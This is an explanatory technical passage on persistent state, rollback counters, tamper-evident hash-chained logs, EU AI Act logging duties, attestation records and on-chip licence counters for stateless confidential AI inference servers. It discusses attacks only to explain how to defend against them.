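A customer's writable volume changes far more often than an image. Its encryption and integrity checks still accept an old copy, so detecting one would require a counter that advances with the writes. Confidential virtual machines have no suitable built-in counter, according to Sommer and colleagues. SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single programs, had one on some processors, but each step took 60 to 250 milliseconds and the counter could wear out within days. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reached 13 steps per second, or about 77 milliseconds each, which is within that range. *CRISP* (2024) found the counters in ordinary security chips slow and short-lived too, and preferred one built into a type of flash memory.

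One slow hardware counter can protect many servers if they share it. The remote service in *Trust Management as a Service* keeps the latest hash of every protected volume in a database, and only this database needs the counter. If an attacker restored an old copy of a volume, its hash would not match the latest one in the database.

Advancing the counter less often also saves time. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) suggests recording the hash of the whole dataset only periodically. In CVM-Store, an outside service advances the counter once per batch of writes, every 1 to 281 milliseconds. An attacker can undo at most one write if the counter advances with every write, but with batches, a crash can undo everything since the last completed batch.

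A crash can also look like an attack. Suppose a server advances the counter from 7 to 8 and loses power before it saves the new data. After the restart, the data is numbered 7 but the counter is at 8, as if someone had restored an old copy. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes this problem and adds that a counter normally belongs to one machine, so work can't easily move to another. An operator with 100 interchangeable servers therefore has a good reason to keep the counter in a remote service.

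### A log the server cannot rewrite

A server without persistent storage has to send its log elsewhere, ideally to a store that lets servers add entries but not change or delete them. An intruder with administrator rights can edit a local log, but can't alter entries that such a store received before the break-in. The intruder can still send false entries or stop sending any.

Whoever runs the log store might still be able to change the entries. A hash chain helps detect this because each entry's hash also covers the previous hash. Real systems use an algorithm such as SHA-256. The simplified version below multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. The log records failed logins per hour.

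| Hour | Failed logins | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129 | 29 |
| 3 | 30 | 7 × 29 + 30 = 233 | 33 |

Suppose someone changes the 45 to a 5 to hide an attack. The second hash should now be 7 × 12 + 5 = 89, but the log has 29, so the edit is visible. If they correct the 29 to 89, the third hash should be 53 (from 7 × 89 + 30 = 653), but the log has 33. If they correct that too, the whole log is consistent again. An auditor would then notice the change only by comparing the 53 with a copy of the original 33 that the log's owner can't alter.

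Deleting the last entry doesn't even require new calculation, because the first two entries, with the hashes 12 and 29, are a valid chain by themselves. Again, only a copy of the 33 held elsewhere would reveal that there had been a third entry.

A real hash is 32 bytes, so the log store can send the latest one to an auditor or a public log every minute. Someone could then change or delete only the last minute's entries without being detected. Sommer and colleagues protect their log with codes that depend on a secret key and a counter, so nobody can recalculate the chain without the key. But an intruder who controls the server may be able to use the key too.

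### What a crash or a restart erases

If a server sends its log every five seconds and answers ten requests per second, a power failure can erase the records of up to 50 requests. Tinfoil has a similar gap because its router sends usage records within a few seconds of each response. An operator could close the gap by holding back each answer until the log store confirms the record, but every user would then wait for the log store, and the service would stop if it failed. It is probably better to require this confirmation only for rare, important events such as an administrator's login.

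An attacker might also crash a server to destroy its most recent records. Numbering the entries makes missing ones visible, except at the end of the log. If the server also sends a short message every few seconds, even when nothing has happened, the operator will notice when the messages stop, but investigators still won't know what happened during the gap.

Frequent restarts shorten a break-in but also make it harder to investigate, because each restart erases the evidence in memory. Investigators often need that evidence to find out how the attacker got in and what they took. If a server restarts every hour and the operator discovers a break-in the next day, the memory will contain nothing useful.

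Privacy protections make investigations even harder. The host of a confidential virtual machine can't make a readable copy of the virtual machine's memory, even to help the police. Apple left remote login and debugging tools out of its servers. NVIDIA allows for emergency access with separate approval. Investigators could use that access, but so could an attacker who obtained the approval.

An operator who suspects a break-in can disconnect the server from the network and leave it running. This preserves the evidence in memory, but investigators still need a way to read it. The approved image could include a program that copies the memory, encrypts the copy for the investigators and runs only if two people authorise it. There seems to be no published test of such a program on an inference server.

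### Privacy promises and the duty to keep logs

Some operators deliberately keep few logs. Apple warns that an ordinary AI service might record thousands of users' requests during a single troubleshooting session. Apple's own servers have no general-purpose logging, and only records whose format Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave them. According to SecurityWeek, Apple has published the source code of the program that filters these records.

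Tinfoil records the customer's access key, the model, the time, the number of tokens and the server that answered, but not the prompt or the response. The code that creates these records is public, and attestation covers it, so customers can check what leaves the router.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to keep the systems' automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as they control those logs. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

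A provider is, roughly, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* gives the same six-month minimum under Article 26 for deployers, the organisations that use these systems. High-risk systems include those for remote biometric identification and for ranking job applicants, but usually not ordinary chat assistants. A company that only rents out inference servers may be neither a provider nor a deployer, but its customers may still demand logs from it.

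These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, doesn't change the text of Articles 12, 19 or 26, but it postpones the date from which they apply:

| Type of system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems linked to products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
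| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other high-risk systems that are already in use when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. For some Annex I products, the Commission can limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 if other EU law already gives equal protection. The EU has also given its AI Office the power to order companies it supervises to keep data it needs to check compliance, but such an order can't recover data that a stateless server has already erased.

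Article 19 doesn't require the inference server to have a disk, so an operator can comply by keeping the logs elsewhere. Deciding what the logs should contain is harder. Suppose a company uses a model to rank job applicants, and a rejected applicant complains five months later. A record of the time and the number of tokens shows that the model ran, but it doesn't help explain the ranking. For that, the company would need at least the prompt and the response. It could encrypt both and store them on its own systems so that the inference service doesn't have to keep them, but this would give thieves a reason to attack the company's log.

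The Act doesn't require tamper-proof logs either. The Help Net Security article argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed. This seems exaggerated, since a regulator could compare the log with other records, and the article's author may have an interest in the claim because he or she is developing a way to sign logs. But a hash chain with a copy of the latest hash stored off the server takes so few resources that operators have little reason not to use one.

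### Which software ran, and what did it do?

An auditor might want to know which software a server was running on 3 March, or what output it sent a particular user that day. Attestation can help only with the first question, and only if another machine kept the signed statement, because a stateless server loses its own copy. The key service is a good place to store these statements. If it keeps every statement it accepts, it will have a record of which server started which software, and when.

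A public log can then link each measurement to a release. Apple lists every release for its servers in such a log, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for downloading these releases and running them in a virtual machine. Apple may take up to 90 days to publish the software for a release, so the release may serve users for nearly three months before outsiders can see it. Apple plans to let researchers examine live servers in Google's data centres through a special research mode.

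Tinfoil includes the server's name in every response, and its router publishes which release each server is running. A customer who saves the response and the router's list can later show which release produced an answer.

Human auditors can check things that attestation doesn't cover, such as how staff set up new servers. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) contains a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which examined Apple's statement about its controls over this process from May 2025 to April 2026. That period ended before Apple announced it would also use Google's data centres.

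None of these checks would show what the model told a user. After an attack like Eclypsium's, which altered the weights in memory, an auditor would need a record of the model's answers to find the false medical advice. If the record also included the prompt and the model's settings, the auditor could repeat the request on a clean copy of the model and compare the answers, although they can differ slightly between runs even without an attack.

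### Should an accelerator have memory of its own?

Some proposals for governing AI would require chips that can keep data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses accelerators that could report how much computing they have done, or block use without a licence. The paper grew out of a workshop and sets out open research questions, not a finished design.

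The licence shows why such a chip needs persistent memory. Suppose licence number 8 allows an accelerator to run for 1,000 hours. Without persistent memory, the owner could use up the hours, cut the power and load licence 8 again, and the chip would treat it as new. A persistent counter set to 8 would prevent this, because the chip would then accept only licence 9 or higher.

The chip also has to store a count of the hours it has used. Constant writing would wear out flash memory, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, such as once an hour. But an owner could then repeatedly cut the power after 59 minutes, and none of that time would count. To prevent this, a capacitor could supply enough power to save the count when the electricity fails. Another suggestion is to round the count up at every start. If the chip added a full hour each time, the owner would gain nothing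 by cutting the power early.

The count has to be on the chip, in memory that the owner can't reset, because these licences are meant to work offline and the owner might have a reason to cheat. A remote service could keep the count for a chip that is always online, but the owner controls the network connection and could block or delay messages to the service.

Keeping a small memory on the chip conflicts with removing all storage, but not with most of the reasons for removing it. O'Gara and colleagues want only one component of the chip to be able to read or write this memory. A licence and a few counters might need a few hundred bytes, which is too little for altered weights and most malicious programs, and the chip would never run this data as code. An accelerator with this memory but no firmware flash would give an intruder fewer places to hide than one with ordinary flash.

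But an attacker who found a flaw in the component that controls this memory might raise the licence counter until the chip rejected every valid licence. Repeating this across a data centre could disable thousands of accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues also point out that engineers designed today's secure memory and counters for different threats, and that governments could misuse control over chips. An operator who only wants to keep intruders out has little reason to accept these risks, so regulation or a condition of sale would probably have to require such memory.

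### What has to persist

The table lists the smallest practical set of persistent data for a stateless server whose accelerators have no firmware flash. The sizes are rough.

| Data | Size | Where it is | Who may write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the manufacturer's public keys | 48 bytes | Fuses | The manufacturer, once |
| Minimum firmware version | 16 bytes | Fuses | The firmware updater, upwards only |
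| Secret key for signing attestation statements | Tens of bytes | The processor or root-of-trust chip | The manufacturer or the chip itself, once |
| Start-up firmware | Tens of megabytes or more | Flash chips on the server's board | The updater, after a signature check, or a technician who unlocks the chip |
| Images and encrypted weights | Gigabytes to terabytes | Network store or checked local disk | The release system, after a second person's approval |
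| Approved measurements and the key to the weights | Kilobytes | Key service | Two authorised people acting together |
| Logs | Grows with use | Append-only store | Servers may add entries, and the store deletes them when the retention period ends |
| Latest log hash | 32 bytes | An auditor or public log | The log store may add new values but not change old ones |

The two sets of fuses and the secret key take up little more than 100 bytes per chip. A chip with offline licences would also need to store its counters and current licence, which only its security component could write.
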